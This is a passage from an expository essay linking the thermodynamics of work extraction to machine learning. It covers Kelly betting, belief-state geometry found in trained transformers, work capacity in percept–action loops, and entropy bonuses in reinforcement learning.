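The formula for work is the strongest support for the abstract reading. Dividing by kT gives W/kT = ln P(data | θ) + L ln N, whose right-hand side contains only probabilities and counts. Doubling the temperature therefore doubles every agent's work without changing their ranking. On this view, the theorem holds for any learner scored by log-likelihood.

*Laws of thermodynamics for exponential families* (Balsubramani, 2025) extends the correspondence by treating log-loss learning as a problem in statistical mechanics and finding exact counterparts in it for work, heat and thermodynamic cycles. *Agentic Information Theory* (Crutchfield and Jurgens, 2025) treats the informational and thermodynamic descriptions of an agent as parallel. It reproduces the curves from the overfitting experiment to illustrate that an engine's work rate can signal how its learning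 is going. Because the work rate is a constant minus the loss, machine-learning engineers already monitor the equivalent signal whenever they plot training and test losses.

That convenience is also a reason for doubt, since engineers were already plotting losses without thermodynamics. If the formula holds without temperature, heat or work, physics may contribute only the units.

### The same formula in gambling

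In 1956 John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, derived an equivalent formula for a gambler. Suppose that N horses run in each race, and that a bookmaker pays N dollars for every dollar staked on the winner. The gambler divides all of their capital among the horses in proportion to a model's probabilities, and does the same with the proceeds in the next race. Each race multiplies the capital by N times the probability that the model gave to the winner. After L races, a gambler who started with one dollar has a capital whose logarithm is

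ln P(results | θ) + L ln N.

This is W/kT for the engine. If the 50,000 tokens were horses, a gambler who bet according to the probabilities of a language model with a loss of 2.0 nats would multiply their capital by a geometric average of about 6,800 per token.

*Analogy between gambling and measurement-based work extraction* (Vinkler, Permuter and Merhav, 2014) matches Kelly's betting problem to Szilard's one-molecule engine. The winning horse corresponds to the side of the box that holds the molecule, and a tip about the race corresponds to a noisy measurement of that side. The stakes correspond to the final position of the divider, and the logarithm of the capital corresponds to the extracted work divided by kT. In both problems, the best policy is to divide the money or volume in proportion to the probabilities.

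Kelly explained why a gambler should care about the logarithm of capital. If two horses have win probabilities of 80% and 20%, and a winning bet returns two dollars for each dollar staked, a gambler who maximizes expected capital stakes everything on the favourite. Expected capital then grows by 60% per race, but the gambler has only an 11% chance of surviving ten races. Maximizing the expected logarithm means staking 80% of the capital on the favourite and 20% on the other horse, after which the capital typically grows by about 21% per race. The engine that gave probability 1 to a 0 after ten 0s has the same flaw as the strategy of staking everything on the favourite.

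The betting analogy partly succeeds as an objection to using the theorem for neural networks. The ranking of models by log-likelihood follows from the rules of probability and a payoff that multiplies, without the second law. A network's loss already gives all the information about its predictions that the equivalent work would. The physics does add facts, including how much heat a bad prediction wastes and that no better device could extract more from the same source, but these apply to engines that actually run on a tape's order.

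The analogy with betting leaves out some of the physics. Vinkler and colleagues ignore the energy needed to erase memory, which in effect gives the demon unlimited memory. Physicists who study ratchets have to count that energy, and the proof that efficient memory must be predictive depends on it. But the memory terms cancel in the formula that connects work to likelihood, so the part of ratchet theory that most resembles machine learning lacks the theory's most distinctive physical ingredient.

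The analogy is useful because results can pass from one field to the other. Vinkler and his co-authors used betting theory to find good ways of running an engine when nobody knows the relevant probabilities and when each cycle loses some energy to friction. For the abstract reading to benefit machine learning in a similar way, it would need a theorem about engines that yields something new about trained networks, and the equivalence of work and likelihood isn't such a theorem.

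### Average work and attitudes to risk

Arcos, Faist and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adversarial Thermodynamics* that a gambler's wealth multiplies from round to round, while work adds up. Maximizing average work leads to proportional division without Kelly's argument for the logarithm. But an agent might also care how much its work varies, in which case it should use a different strategy.

In their version of Szilard's engine, Bob places a partition in a box, a referee puts a molecule on one side at random, and Alice moves the partition without knowing which side was chosen. Suppose that Bob starts in the middle and the molecule is on the left 80% of the time. If Alice cares only about average work, she moves the partition until the left side takes up 80% of the box. She averages 0.19 kT and loses 0.92 kT whenever the molecule is on the right. Arcos and colleagues describe aversion to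 risk by a number r, and the best share for each side is proportional to

P^(1/(1+r)) × Q^(r/(1+r)),

where P is the side's probability and Q its original share of the box. At r = 1, Alice stops when the left side takes up two thirds of the box. Her average falls to 0.15 kT, but a bad round now costs her only 0.41 kT. As r grows without limit, she leaves the partition where it is.

The model that extracts the most work is therefore also the one with the highest likelihood only if the score is average work. A cautious Alice knows the true probability but acts as if it were two thirds. Someone who saw only where she put the partition couldn't tell her apart from an Alice who cares about average work and wrongly thinks the probability is two thirds. So even in this small engine, an observer has to know either what an agent predicts or what it is trying to achieve to infer the other from its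 behaviour.

For language models, the correspondence holds only for losses that measure prediction. It covers next-token training and any later stage that fits a model to example answers by log-likelihood. A grader's score in reinforcement learning isn't the log-likelihood of a fixed set of data, so the formula can't convert it into an amount of work. The formula also assumes that the agent cannot influence the symbols it will read. For agents that can, Fiderer and colleagues conclude that prediction and energy efficiency may conflict.

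## Whether trained transformers show memory matching

An efficient extractor needs memory that predicts its source, and ranking models by work or by likelihood gives the same order. A network trained only to predict might therefore develop the same memory as the extractor. Researchers have tested this by training small transformers on sequences from sources they designed and looking inside the networks for the memory each source requires.

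The physicists' proof doesn't guarantee memory matching in trained transformers, because it covers only machines that read one symbol at a time. A transformer has all the preceding tokens available at every step, much as Merhav's engines have a whole segment of tape. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, point out that an earlier theorem does cover recurrent networks, which carry a memory from token to token. To predict as well as possible, such a network must keep all the information in past tokens that is relevant to future ones. They had no such theorem for transformers, only a hypothesis to test.

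### What a predictor has to keep track of

Suppose a source endlessly repeats a 0, a 1 and a random bit, as in 010011010. An observer who knows this rule but starts reading at an unknown point gives each of the three positions a probability of 1/3. If the observer reads 01, the random bit must come next. If the observer reads 10, it is equally likely to be the fixed 1 followed by a random 0 or a random 1 followed by the fixed 0. In both cases, whether the observer has read 01 or 10, the next token is as likely to be 0 as 1. But the token after that is certain to be 0 if the observer read 01, and has a 75% chance of being 1 if the observer read 10. A predictor that stored only its odds for the next token could not distinguish the two cases and would do worse one step later.

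The observer's probabilities for the hidden states of the source make up the belief state. When a token x arrives, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

b′(j) = Σᵢ b(i) · T(x, j | i) / Σᵢ,ₖ b(i) · T(x, k | i)

Here b(i) is the probability of state i before the update, and T(x, j | i) is the probability that a source in state i emits x and moves to state j. The belief states that keep recurring after the observer has worked out where it is in the pattern correspond to the causal states.

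### Belief states in small transformers

Shai and colleagues used a source called Mess3, which has three hidden states and emits three tokens, each a noisy clue to the state. A belief about the state consists of three probabilities, which can be plotted as a point in a triangle. The beliefs of an ideal observer form a fractal in that triangle, a pattern that repeats at ever smaller scales. After training a transformer on Mess3, they recorded its residual stream, the list of numbers (here 64) that each layer reads and adds to. They then fitted a linear probe, which estimates each probability as a weighted sum of those numbers, and its estimates reproduced the fractal.

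The pattern appeared gradually during training, and a probe fitted to 20% of the inputs also worked on the other 80%. When the researchers shuffled the beliefs so that each was paired with the wrong input, the probe's estimates collapsed to the centre of the triangle.

In Mess3, the next-token probabilities determine the belief, so the experiment can't show that the network keeps more information than it needs to predict the next token. Another source emits two random bits and then a third that depends on whether the first two differ. It has 36 belief states, many of which have identical next-token probabilities. Distances between the network's representations of these states closely followed the distances between the true beliefs (R², the share of variation the fit accounts for, was 0.95) and only loosely followed the distances between next-token probabilities (R² = 0.31). The network had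 kept distinctions that made no difference to its prediction of the next token, as memory matching requires.

No theorem requires a network to store its beliefs in a form that a linear probe can find. Shai and colleagues mention a transformer with hand-set weights that predicts the two-bit source perfectly but doesn't store its beliefs linearly. The linear layout seen in trained transformers is therefore a finding about training.

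The 2024 experiments did not show how a transformer arrives at its beliefs. Bayes' rule processes a sequence one token at a time, while a transformer's attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, process all positions in parallel. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, found that the heads carry out a partial, parallel version of the update. They built this constraint into the equations for ideal prediction and could then predict the attention patterns and the resulting geometry in detail.

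### One memory or several

Proofs about extractors establish what a memory must contain but not how it must be organized. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) studied how a trained transformer organizes it. They ran five small sources side by side and merged their outputs into one of 432 tokens. Nothing in the data marks a token as a combination of five parts. A single memory for the whole system needs 242 dimensions, meaning 242 numbers that can vary independently. Because the sources are independent, five separate memories of two dimensions each, ten in total, lose no information. In the trained transformer, 11 dimensions captured 95% of the variation in the residual stream.

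The researchers then replaced some tokens at random. The reader can't tell which tokens are genuine, so its beliefs about the five sources become entangled, and separate memories lose predictive information. The networks still came to use roughly ten dimensions within a few hundred training steps. They later added dimensions and recovered the lost accuracy when there was a lot of noise, but kept separate memories throughout when there was little. Recurrent networks showed a similar but less clear-cut tendency.

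This departs from memory matching, because an extractor without waste keeps all the predictive information at every step, whereas these networks lost some of it during one stage of training in exchange for a simpler layout. The theory of ratchets describes only the best finished agent and does not predict the order in which a network learns things during training.

### Transformers that watch interacting agents

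The sources in these experiments didn't respond to anything outside themselves. In *From monoliths to modules*, Boyd, Nowak and colleagues (2025) worked out how to split a large transducer into smaller ones when influence runs in only one direction. Ehrlich and colleagues extended the idea to loops, in which each agent's output is the other agent's next input.

In their main experiment, one agent has three memory states and three output symbols, and the other has two of each. The symbol an agent receives determines which table of probabilities it uses next. A four-layer transformer reads the pair of symbols from each round as one token and predicts the next pair. Its outputs do not reach the agents.

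A single joint memory would have to distinguish 12 combinations of the agents' memory states and the symbol in transit, which takes 11 dimensions. But an observer who sees every symbol that passes between the agents can update its beliefs about each agent separately, and then needs only five dimensions. After 50,000 training steps, probes of the transformer's last layer recovered the belief states of both agents with an R² of at least 0.992.

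That figure is less impressive than it looks because the sequences are only eight rounds long, and when Ehrlich and colleagues swapped the agents' roles, probes of the untrained network already reached at least 0.83. The controls are more informative. Probes for shuffled beliefs failed throughout training, probes for beliefs from two rounds earlier did worse than probes for current beliefs, and training cut the error for the true beliefs by a factor of 40 to 280.

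A network may not use the information that a probe can read from it. To test this, the researchers replaced the last layer's belief about one agent with the belief from a different sequence, leaving the belief about the other agent unchanged. They compared the new output with a target, the prediction that Bayes' rule gives for this pair of beliefs. The edit removed about 98% of the relative entropy between the original output and the target. When they moved a belief only part of the way, the output shifted by a corresponding amount.

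Such edits required a separately fitted map from beliefs to activations. Running the probes in reverse did not work well enough, apparently because a probe sometimes picks up faint directions that correlate with the belief but have little effect on the output. The edits come after almost all of the network's computation, so they test how the network turns beliefs into predictions, not how it updates those beliefs.

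One kind of agent could not be steered reliably. It has two memory states and emits a 1 only when it returns from the second to the first. In loops that included this agent, three of the four types of edit closed between 69% and 90% of the gap. The fourth, which changed the belief about its partner, left the output farther from the target than no edit (−41%). A more careful version, designed not to disturb the belief about the other agent, closed only 14% of the gap. Ehrlich and colleagues have no explanation yet.

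They also tested larger groups in a version of the game of telephone, where a hub passes each agent's symbol to the next agent in a ring. A joint memory for N of these agents takes 9ᴺ − 1 dimensions, while separate memories take 8N, so five agents need 59,048 dimensions jointly or 40 separately. With three or more agents, the number of dimensions that captured 95% of the variation in the network differed by at most one from the number for ideal separate beliefs. Ideal joint beliefs would have needed 2.5 to 11 times as many.

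Hiding one agent's symbols removes this advantage, because uncertainty about the missing symbols makes the beliefs about the two agents depend on each other. For a pair of agents with five memory states each, ideal beliefs take 8 dimensions if the observer sees both agents' output and about 22 if it sees only one's. Transformers trained on the full stream used 16 dimensions on average, and those trained on half of it used 27 or 28. The network trained on half the stream used more dimensions in all ten comparisons, but there was no difference in the number of dimensions needed to account for 80% of the variation.

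### What the experiments add to the abstract reading

These transformers don't extract work, and their loss doesn't include heat, so heat can't have favoured one kind of memory over another. Yet they learned belief states whose geometry and approximate number of dimensions the researchers had calculated beforehand. This is good evidence for the abstract reading as it applies to memory, which is that a system under pressure to predict well tends to acquire predictive memory, whether the pressure comes from a heat bath or a training loss.

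A defender of the physical reading can accept all of this. The calculations came from computational mechanics, the general theory of optimal prediction from which ratchet theory also took its causal states, and they don't use the second law. The physics adds the claim that losing predictive information dissipates heat, and no experiment on transformers has tested that claim.

An energy-efficient generator would need retrodictive memory, but a language model generates text using weights trained to predict text, which give it the predictive memory suited to an extractor. A trained network's memory reflects the loss that shaped it, and may not be the kind that saves energy when the network is later used.

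### Pretrained models and ordinary text

The networks in these studies were small and trained on artificial data. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested six pretrained language models with up to 9 billion parameters, small by current standards but trained on ordinary text. They gave each model 20,000 tokens from a hidden Markov model, written as the letters F, Q and V. Without further training, the language model had to infer the source from the prompt alone. After 15,000 tokens, linear probes recovered the belief states with a peak R² between 0.83 and 0.99 across 40 sources.

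For two of the four families of sources, the activations contained more information about the beliefs than the true next-token probabilities do. When the researchers replaced the beliefs at the last ten positions, the predictions moved towards those that the new beliefs imply, and random beliefs had no such effect. It is unclear whether the models use the extra information for predictions beyond the next token. Sequences with only short-range patterns also gave fairly high R² values for most families, so part of the fit doesn't depend on the full belief. The researchers' main model was typically no more accurate than a predictor that uses only the last three to five tokens, though its activations usually contained enough information to do better.

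The evidence is weaker for ordinary language, where nobody knows the true hidden states. In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) created a known hidden state by using a variable with eight values to shift a language model's activations as it wrote text. The variable changed about every 20 tokens and could move only to a neighbouring value on a ring. A 110-million-parameter transformer trained on this text tracked the ideal beliefs with an R² of 0.49. A control network, trained on text whose variable could jump to any other value, reached 0.41 on the same documents. Most of the fit therefore came from recognizing the current value, and only about 0.08 came from learning how the variable moves.

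In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) searched Gemma-2-9B, a pretrained model, for groups of features that might encode a belief. In 5 of 13 candidate groups, the features together predicted the next token better than the group's best single feature did. None of three randomly assembled groups showed this advantage. Only one of the 5 also did well when Levinson used it to steer the model's output. That group seems to concern grammatical person, and its predictive advantage appeared only near the extremes, not for the mixtures that would be most typical of a belief. Levinson calls the evidence preliminary.

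Other research casts doubt on whether such memories are coherent and stable. Ehrlich and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Vafa and colleagues, in which models that passed the standard tests for an internal model of the world were found to have incoherent ones under stricter tests, which rest on the same principle as causal states. They also cite Pereira and Zuidema, who reported in 2026 that a transformer can encode a puzzle's state accurately and then fail to maintain it while reasoning. Putting the earlier representation back partly restored performance. A probe that succeeds at one moment therefore doesn't show that a network has the dependable memory of an ideal extractor.

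### Modelling an agent and having a goal

In the experiment with interacting agents, the agents are transducers with fixed tables, and nothing in their definition makes one outcome better for them than another. The network can therefore represent their inner states without representing goals. Ehrlich and colleagues also prove that any joint process can be read as agents in a loop. Finding separate memories in the network thus shows that the data split conveniently into two parts, which needn't be agents in any richer sense.

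Even if the agents had goals, representing their states would not give the network those goals. In the telephone experiment, one network tracks up to five agents at once. If modelling an agent meant sharing its goal, a network that tracked five agents with conflicting goals would have all five goals. It would also be hard to say how the network pursued them, because its only output is probabilities that never reach the agents.

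The standard mathematical model of an agent with a limited view of its surroundings separates the agent's beliefs from its reward. *State Trace Rationale As Auxiliary Task in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the model as having rules for how the surroundings change, rules for what the agent observes, and a reward. The belief state is the probability of each hidden state given the agent's observations and actions so far. Calculating it requires both sets of rules but not the reward, which matters only for choosing actions. Two agents with the same history and opposite rewards therefore have the same belief state, and even a perfect probe for beliefs couldn't distinguish them.

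Language models are a harder case, because people with goals wrote much of the text they learn from. Ehrlich and colleagues discuss a 2024 study in which Zhu and colleagues decoded, from a model's attention heads, both what a story's protagonist believes and what an all-knowing observer would believe. To predict a story about a thief, a model may likewise need to represent what the thief wants. When the model writes the story, that representation helps determine what happens next, so the text may tend towards the theft. Under the minimal definition, the theft would be a goal of the model only if the model's behaviour kept tending towards it as circumstances changed, including when the story was about someone else.

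## What changes when actions affect later inputs

An agent that reads a tape can't influence which symbols it will meet next. Goals matter most for systems that can influence their inputs, such as a chess program, whose moves help determine its opponent's replies. Fiderer and colleagues extended the theory of work extraction to this setting, the percept–action loop. In each round, the agent emits a symbol, the action, and the environment returns a symbol, the percept. The environment can have a memory too, so a percept may depend on actions from many rounds earlier. The same physical cell carries the action out and the percept back, so both come from the same alphabet.

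### Work rate and work capacity

Between rounds, the agent starts with a percept Sₜ and a memory Mₜ and turns them into its next action Aₜ₊₁ and a new memory Mₜ₊₁. By the second law, the work it can extract in doing so is at most the entropy that the cell and the memory gain together. In units of kT ln 2,

W ≤ H(Aₜ₊₁, Mₜ₊₁) − H(Sₜ, Mₜ),

where H is the Shannon entropy in bits. Over a long run, the sum of these limits hardly changes if each action is paired with the percept that follows it instead of the one before it. Only the two ends of the sum differ, and their share of the average shrinks to nothing. The average limit is therefore the average of H(Aₜ, Mₜ) − H(Sₜ, Mₜ).

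The joint entropy H(Aₜ, Mₜ) equals H(Mₜ) + H(Aₜ | Mₜ), where H(Aₜ | Mₜ) is the uncertainty about the action that remains for someone who knows the memory. The percept term splits in the same way, and the two copies of H(Mₜ) cancel. This leaves

work rate = average of [H(Aₜ | Mₜ) − H(Sₜ | Mₜ)],

or the average action uncertainty minus the average percept uncertainty, both given the agent's memory. The percept term works as it does on a tape, where an agent can extract more from a symbol it can predict. The action term measures the randomness of the cell on its way out. Mₜ is the memory that the agent writes in the same step as the action Aₜ, so it can contain a record of the choice. If it does, the action term is zero, however random the choice was.

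Work capacity is the highest work rate that agents with finite memory can reach or approach in a given environment. It can't be negative, because an agent can always return each percept as its next action, which neither takes nor yields work. Nor can it exceed log₂ n for an alphabet of n symbols. If an environment returns every action unchanged, its capacity is zero. The agent could predict every percept by remembering its actions, but this would remove as much uncertainty from the action as from the percept. Without that offset, the agent could write down a bit, get it back and extract a unit of work from it every round, even though the environment does nothing.

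Szilard's one-molecule engine adds a note to that idle environment. Each round, the box comes back unchanged with a note saying which side the molecule is on, and the agent can read the note but not alter it. The capacity is then the most information the note can carry about the molecule's side, which is one bit per round for a perfect measurement. The environment supplies any energy needed to produce the notes.

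### An environment with two actions

The simplest example in the paper has no memory. If the agent's action is 0, the percept is always 0. If the action is 1, the percept is the result of a fair coin toss.

Suppose that the agent chooses 0 with probability p and keeps no record of its choice. A percept of 1 requires both an action of 1 and a lucky toss, so its probability is (1 − p)/2. Writing h(x) for the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability x, the work rate is

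W(p) = h(p) − h((1 − p)/2).

Its slope is log₂[(1 − p)/p] + ½ log₂[(1 + p)/(1 − p)]. Setting this to zero gives 1 − p² = p², so p = 1/√2, or about 0.707. At that value,

h(0.7071) = 0.3536 + 0.5189 = 0.8724 bits,

h(0.1464) = 0.4059 + 0.1950 = 0.6009 bits,

and the difference is 0.272 units per round. Fiderer and colleagues proved that no agent can do better here, whatever its memory.

The optimum is a compromise. An agent gains most from a cell that is disordered when it leaves and orderly when it returns. Fair coin tosses make the outgoing cell as random as possible, but they also bring back many unpredictable percepts. Always choosing 0 makes the percepts perfectly predictable, but it leaves no randomness in the actions. The rounded figures for four agents are:

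| Agent | Action uncertainty | Percept uncertainty | Work rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses 0 with probability 0.707, keeps no record | 0.872 | 0.601 | 0.272 |
| Tosses a fair coin, keeps no record | 1 | 0.811 | 0.189 |
| Always chooses 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Chooses 0 with probability 0.707, records each choice | 0 | 0.293 | −0.293 |

The agents in the top and bottom rows can't be told apart by their actions and percepts alone, even though one gains work and the other loses it.

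The energy comes from the environment, which returns cells more orderly than it received them. If the environment is a physical device, creating that order takes work. For environments without memory, that work can exactly equal the energy the agent gains. It is an open question whether this also holds for environments with memory.

The agent can extract more when the environment does more tidying. If each action passes through two copies of this environment, an action of 1 comes back as a 1 only a quarter of the time, and the capacity is 0.506 units. That is slightly less than twice the single-copy capacity of 0.272, consistent with a general proof that a chain's capacity never exceeds the sum of its parts' capacities. With many copies, almost every action comes back as a 0, and the capacity approaches one unit.

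### The two theorems

Fiderer and colleagues call an agent maximally predictive if its memory predicts the next percept as well as its full history of actions and percepts would. The predictive gap is the information about the next percept, in bits, that the history contains but the memory lacks.

Their Theorem 2 covers environments that the agent's actions don't affect, and such environments are equivalent to tapes. Among agents with a given number of memory states, the efficient ones are exactly those whose actions are completely random and leave no trace in memory, and whose predictive gap is as small as that amount of memory allows. Boyd and colleagues' earlier proof assumed tapes whose statistics stay the same over time. Theorem 2 drops that assumption and also covers agents with too little memory to predict perfectly.

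The proof depends on the two conditions being compatible. We can replace any agent's outputs with coin tosses without changing how it updates its memory. The tape stays the same, so the agent predicts it as well as before, and its outputs are now as random as they can be. In a loop, however, the new outputs would lead to new inputs, so this argument no longer holds.

Theorem 3 shows that the result also fails. There is an environment in which, for every memory size, the most efficient agents, the most predictive agents and the agents with the most random unrecorded actions are three groups with no members in common. The proof uses the two-action environment. The two actions lead to different odds, so any doubt in an agent's memory about whether its last action was 0 or 1 makes its predictions worse. A maximally predictive agent must therefore have a complete record of its actions, which makes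 its action term zero and its work rate zero at best. The work rate is 0.189 units for the agents with the most random actions and 0.272 for the most efficient ones.

The bottom row of the table shows the effect of keeping the record. The record lowers the percept uncertainty by 0.308 bits, which helps the agent, but it also lowers the action uncertainty by 0.872 bits, which hurts it more. In an environment without memory, such a record can never produce a net gain, because the agent's memory is connected to the percept only through the action and so can't reveal more about the percept than about the action. Physically, the agent gains work by letting heat randomize the cell. If it keeps a copy of the result, the cell and the memory are correlated, their joint entropy is lower, and the agent gains that much less work.

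Theorem 3 proves only that such environments exist, not that prediction is wasteful whenever actions affect later inputs. A second example in the paper includes a case where prediction isn't wasteful.

### Adjustable feedback

The second example adds feedback to the golden mean process. After a 1, the next percept is still always 0, whatever the agent does. After a 0, the next percept matches the agent's action with probability (1 + r)/2. At r = 0 the actions make no difference, and the capacity is 1/3 of a unit, the same as for the ordinary golden mean tape. At r = 1 the agent fully controls every percept that follows a 0.

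For maximally predictive agents, Fiderer and colleagues derived the best work rate exactly. Between the two extremes it is

(ρ − h(ρ)) / (1 + ρ), with ρ = (1 + r)/2.

This comes to −0.329 units at r = 0.01, −0.035 at r = 0.5, 0.340 at r = 0.9 and 0.694 at r = 1, which is full control.

The fall from 0.333 to −0.329 when slight feedback is introduced results from the strict definition of "maximally predictive". At r = 0.01, knowing its own action changes the agent's odds for a percept after a 0 from 50:50 to 50.5:49.5, which provides less than a ten-thousandth of a bit of information. A maximally predictive agent must keep even that information, so it has to know its action in every round that follows a 0. It therefore loses a whole bit of action uncertainty in about two thirds of all rounds.

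An agent that tosses a fair coin for each action and remembers only the last percept avoids this loss. Its unrecorded tosses average out the effect of r, so a short calculation gives it 1/3 of a unit at every setting. It does better than the best maximally predictive agent until r reaches about 0.89. At r = 0.01 it is also very nearly maximally predictive, so when feedback is weak, efficiency conflicts with perfect prediction but is compatible with good prediction.

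To find the best agents of any kind, Fiderer and colleagues ran a numerical search from 1,000 random starting points at each setting. Agents with three or four memory states did no better than agents with two. Between the extremes, the best agents predicted better than memoryless ones but worse than maximally predictive ones. Their predictive gap jumped near r = 0.71, where the best agent switches from one memory design to another because the two designs' work rates cross. (The paper does not connect this value with the 0.707 of the simpler example.) The work rate does not jump there, so two agents near the crossing can extract nearly the same work with clearly different memories. This makes memory a less reliable sign of efficiency than it is on a tape.

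At r = 1, prediction and efficiency are compatible again, because an agent can remember what will happen without remembering what it did. After a percept of 1, the best agent always chooses action 1, which has no effect there. After a percept of 0, it chooses action 1 with probability 0.382 and action 0 otherwise. Its memory holds only the next percept. When that percept is going to be 0, the memory doesn't reveal whether the agent chose 0 after a 0 or 1 after a 1. So the agent predicts perfectly and still has 0.694 bits of action uncertainty. Recording the action itself takes work, and prediction causes a loss only where it requires such a record.

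### Why a training loss has no such charge

A language model that works as an agent, for instance by issuing commands to a computer and reading the results, normally keeps its own past outputs in its context, the text it can draw on at each step. Its next-token loss has a counterpart to the percept term, since both fall as predictions improve, but no counterpart to the action term. In the environment with two actions, a network trained to predict the percepts could reach a loss of 0.293 bits if its context included its actions, and only 0.601 bits if it didn't. More information never raises the lowest loss a predictor can achieve. The agent that keeps a record of its actions therefore does better on loss, but the agent that doesn't does better on work rate. On a tape, by contrast, the model that maximised work also maximised likelihood.

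If an agent with a transcript were literally an engine, its work rate couldn't be positive in any environment, because its action term is always zero when its memory includes each action. (The imaginary engine that converted a language model's loss into work avoided this by emitting random symbols and keeping no record of them.) Nothing in ordinary training steers a network away from keeping a record of its actions. Contexts have a maximum length, and long ones take more computation, but these limits apply to observations as much as to actions.

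For the interacting agents that Ehrlich and colleagues studied, an ideal observer's belief about each agent depends on what the agent emitted as well as what it received. The transformers learned such beliefs without any pressure to forget the agent's outputs. But they modeled the interaction without taking part in it, so the experiment can't show what a network does with a record of its own actions.

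Trained agents sometimes differ greatly in how well they predict but little in how well they act, which might look like support for Theorem 3. In *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?*, Che, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with 7 billion parameters by rewarding it for predicting what it would observe after an action. In one version, they swapped the correct observations for ones from unrelated moments. On text-based household tasks with the permitted actions listed, the model trained on correct observations predicted 57% of outcomes correctly and completed 37% of tasks at the first attempt. The model trained on mismatched observations predicted 27% correctly but completed 35% of tasks. The model had completed 11% before training, and it completed 30% after training with rewards decided by coin flips.

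The trained models considered more alternatives before acting and repeated themselves less. The share of steps spent in loops fell from 25% to between 2% and 3% under all three kinds of reward. A memory penalty played no part in this change, and every version could still read its past actions.

*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) gives a more favourable account of prediction. After reinforcement learning on predicting how an environment would respond, the accuracy of a model's predictions while solving tasks rose from 69.9% to 78.3%, and the paper attributes the model's better performance to this improvement. But comparing a model before and after training can't separate the effect of better prediction from the other effects of training, which is why Che and colleagues used mismatched observations. The two papers reach different conclusions about how much prediction helps an agent act, and neither gives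 a reason to think that remembering actions hurts.

According to *Predicting vs. Acting* (2024), language models tuned on human feedback become worse at predicting arbitrary text because they concentrate probability on particular phrases, which helps them plan long answers. The paper suggests that a successful agent may have to make its own future outputs predictable. In the physics, by contrast, an efficient work extractor in the environment with two actions has to keep its outputs unpredictable from its memory.

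### Entropy bonuses

Some methods of reinforcement learning do reward random actions, and their objective resembles the work rate. Williams and Peng proposed the idea in 1991, as *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* (2025) recounts, to stop a system from settling too early on a few actions. In the form that *Stochastic MeanFlow Policies* (2026) gives, the system maximizes the expected sum, with later steps discounted, of

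reward + α · H(π(· | s)),

where π(· | s) is the set of probabilities it gives to its possible actions in situation s, and α is the weight of the bonus. If predictable percepts counted as reward and α were 1, this would look much like action uncertainty minus percept uncertainty. *Soft Actor-Critic* (2018), which describes a widely known method of this type, even calls α the temperature.

The two formulas differ, however, in when they measure uncertainty. An entropy bonus depends on how uncertain the choice is before the system makes it. For a language model, *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (2026) defines this as the uncertainty about the next token given the prompt and all the tokens the model has already written. The chosen token then joins the context without affecting the bonus. The action term in the work rate depends on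 how much uncertainty remains after the choice, given the memory written along with it.

Policy entropy and the action term can differ in either direction. In the environment with two actions, an agent that chooses 0 with probability 0.707 has a policy entropy of 0.872 bits whether or not it records its choices, so an entropy bonus would be the same for both versions. Their work rates are 0.272 and −0.293. An agent that copies each percept into its next action and then forgets it has no policy entropy, since the percept fixes the action, but its action term is positive if the percepts are random.

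Engineers also choose the weight of the bonus, α, and can set it to zero, which gives ordinary reinforcement learning. By contrast, the second law fixes the relative weight of action and percept uncertainty at one to one. An entropy bonus mainly encourages exploration, and engineers can drop it if it doesn't increase rewards. In a percept–action loop, the randomness of the actions contributes to the work extracted.

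Reinforcement learning often makes language models less random. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes models whose choices become nearly deterministic, and traces this partly to clipping, a rule that limits the size of each update. Clipping the updates that make good outputs more likely lowers entropy, a measure of randomness, and clipping those that make bad outputs less likely raises it. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) identifies the tokens that training reinforces as the main cause of the decline. Adding a standard entropy bonus, which rewards randomness, may not help much. *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* cites mathematical tasks in which changing the size of the bonus made no difference to accuracy, and argues that the bonus can fail because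 a language model has a vast number of possible responses and few of them are good.

A training objective could add the missing penalty, which would increase with the amount of information a network's stored state carries about its own actions. On the abstract reading, Theorem 3 would then have a counterpart for that network, because the proof uses only entropies after the formula for the work rate is in place. The entropy bonuses described here contain no such penalty, so the theorem gives no reason to expect a network trained with them to discard information about its past actions.

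## Where a goal could enter the theory

An agent whose actions affect its later inputs can bring about some outcomes and prevent others, so it could in principle have goals. In the theory of the percept–action loop, however, work is the only measure of an agent's performance. Fiderer and colleagues list goals among the topics for future research and suggest two approaches. Researchers could specify the behaviour an agent should show and calculate the minimum energy that behaviour requires, or build rewards into the percepts. Separate research treats reward as a kind of energy.

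### The least cost of a prescribed behaviour

Thompson, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Energetic advantages for quantum agents in online execution of complex strategies*, made the first kind of calculation for agents that answer questions. They describe the desired behaviour as a strategy, a rule that gives the probability of every answer to every possible sequence of questions, in the light of everything asked and answered before. The agent must answer each question before it receives the next. It writes each answer on a cell that starts out random, and it has to leave the questions unchanged, so it can't use them as fuel. The least work per answer, in units of kT ln 2, is then

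log₂ n + I(Z; M) − H(Y | X).

Here n is the number of possible answers, I(Z; M) is the number of bits the agent's new memory holds about the question and answer just exchanged, and H(Y | X) is the uncertainty about the answer given only the question. Turning a random cell into a definite answer takes work, but less if the answer is partly random. Keeping a record of the exchange takes extra work, as does keeping a record of an action in the percept–action loop.

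In their example, Bob repeatedly asks Alice either "Are you hungry?" or "Do you like sheep?", choosing at random each time. If he repeats a question, she must repeat her answer. If he changes the question, she must answer at random. Alice therefore has to remember the last question and her answer to it, which makes four equally likely combinations, or two bits. Her answers take at least 1 + 2 − 1 = 2 units of work each. If she could read a long list of questions before answering any of them, half a unit per answer would be enough. She needs the other 1.5 units when she answers each question at once because only half a bit of the two bits she stores is relevant to her later answers. With a quantum memory, she would need only one unit per answer.

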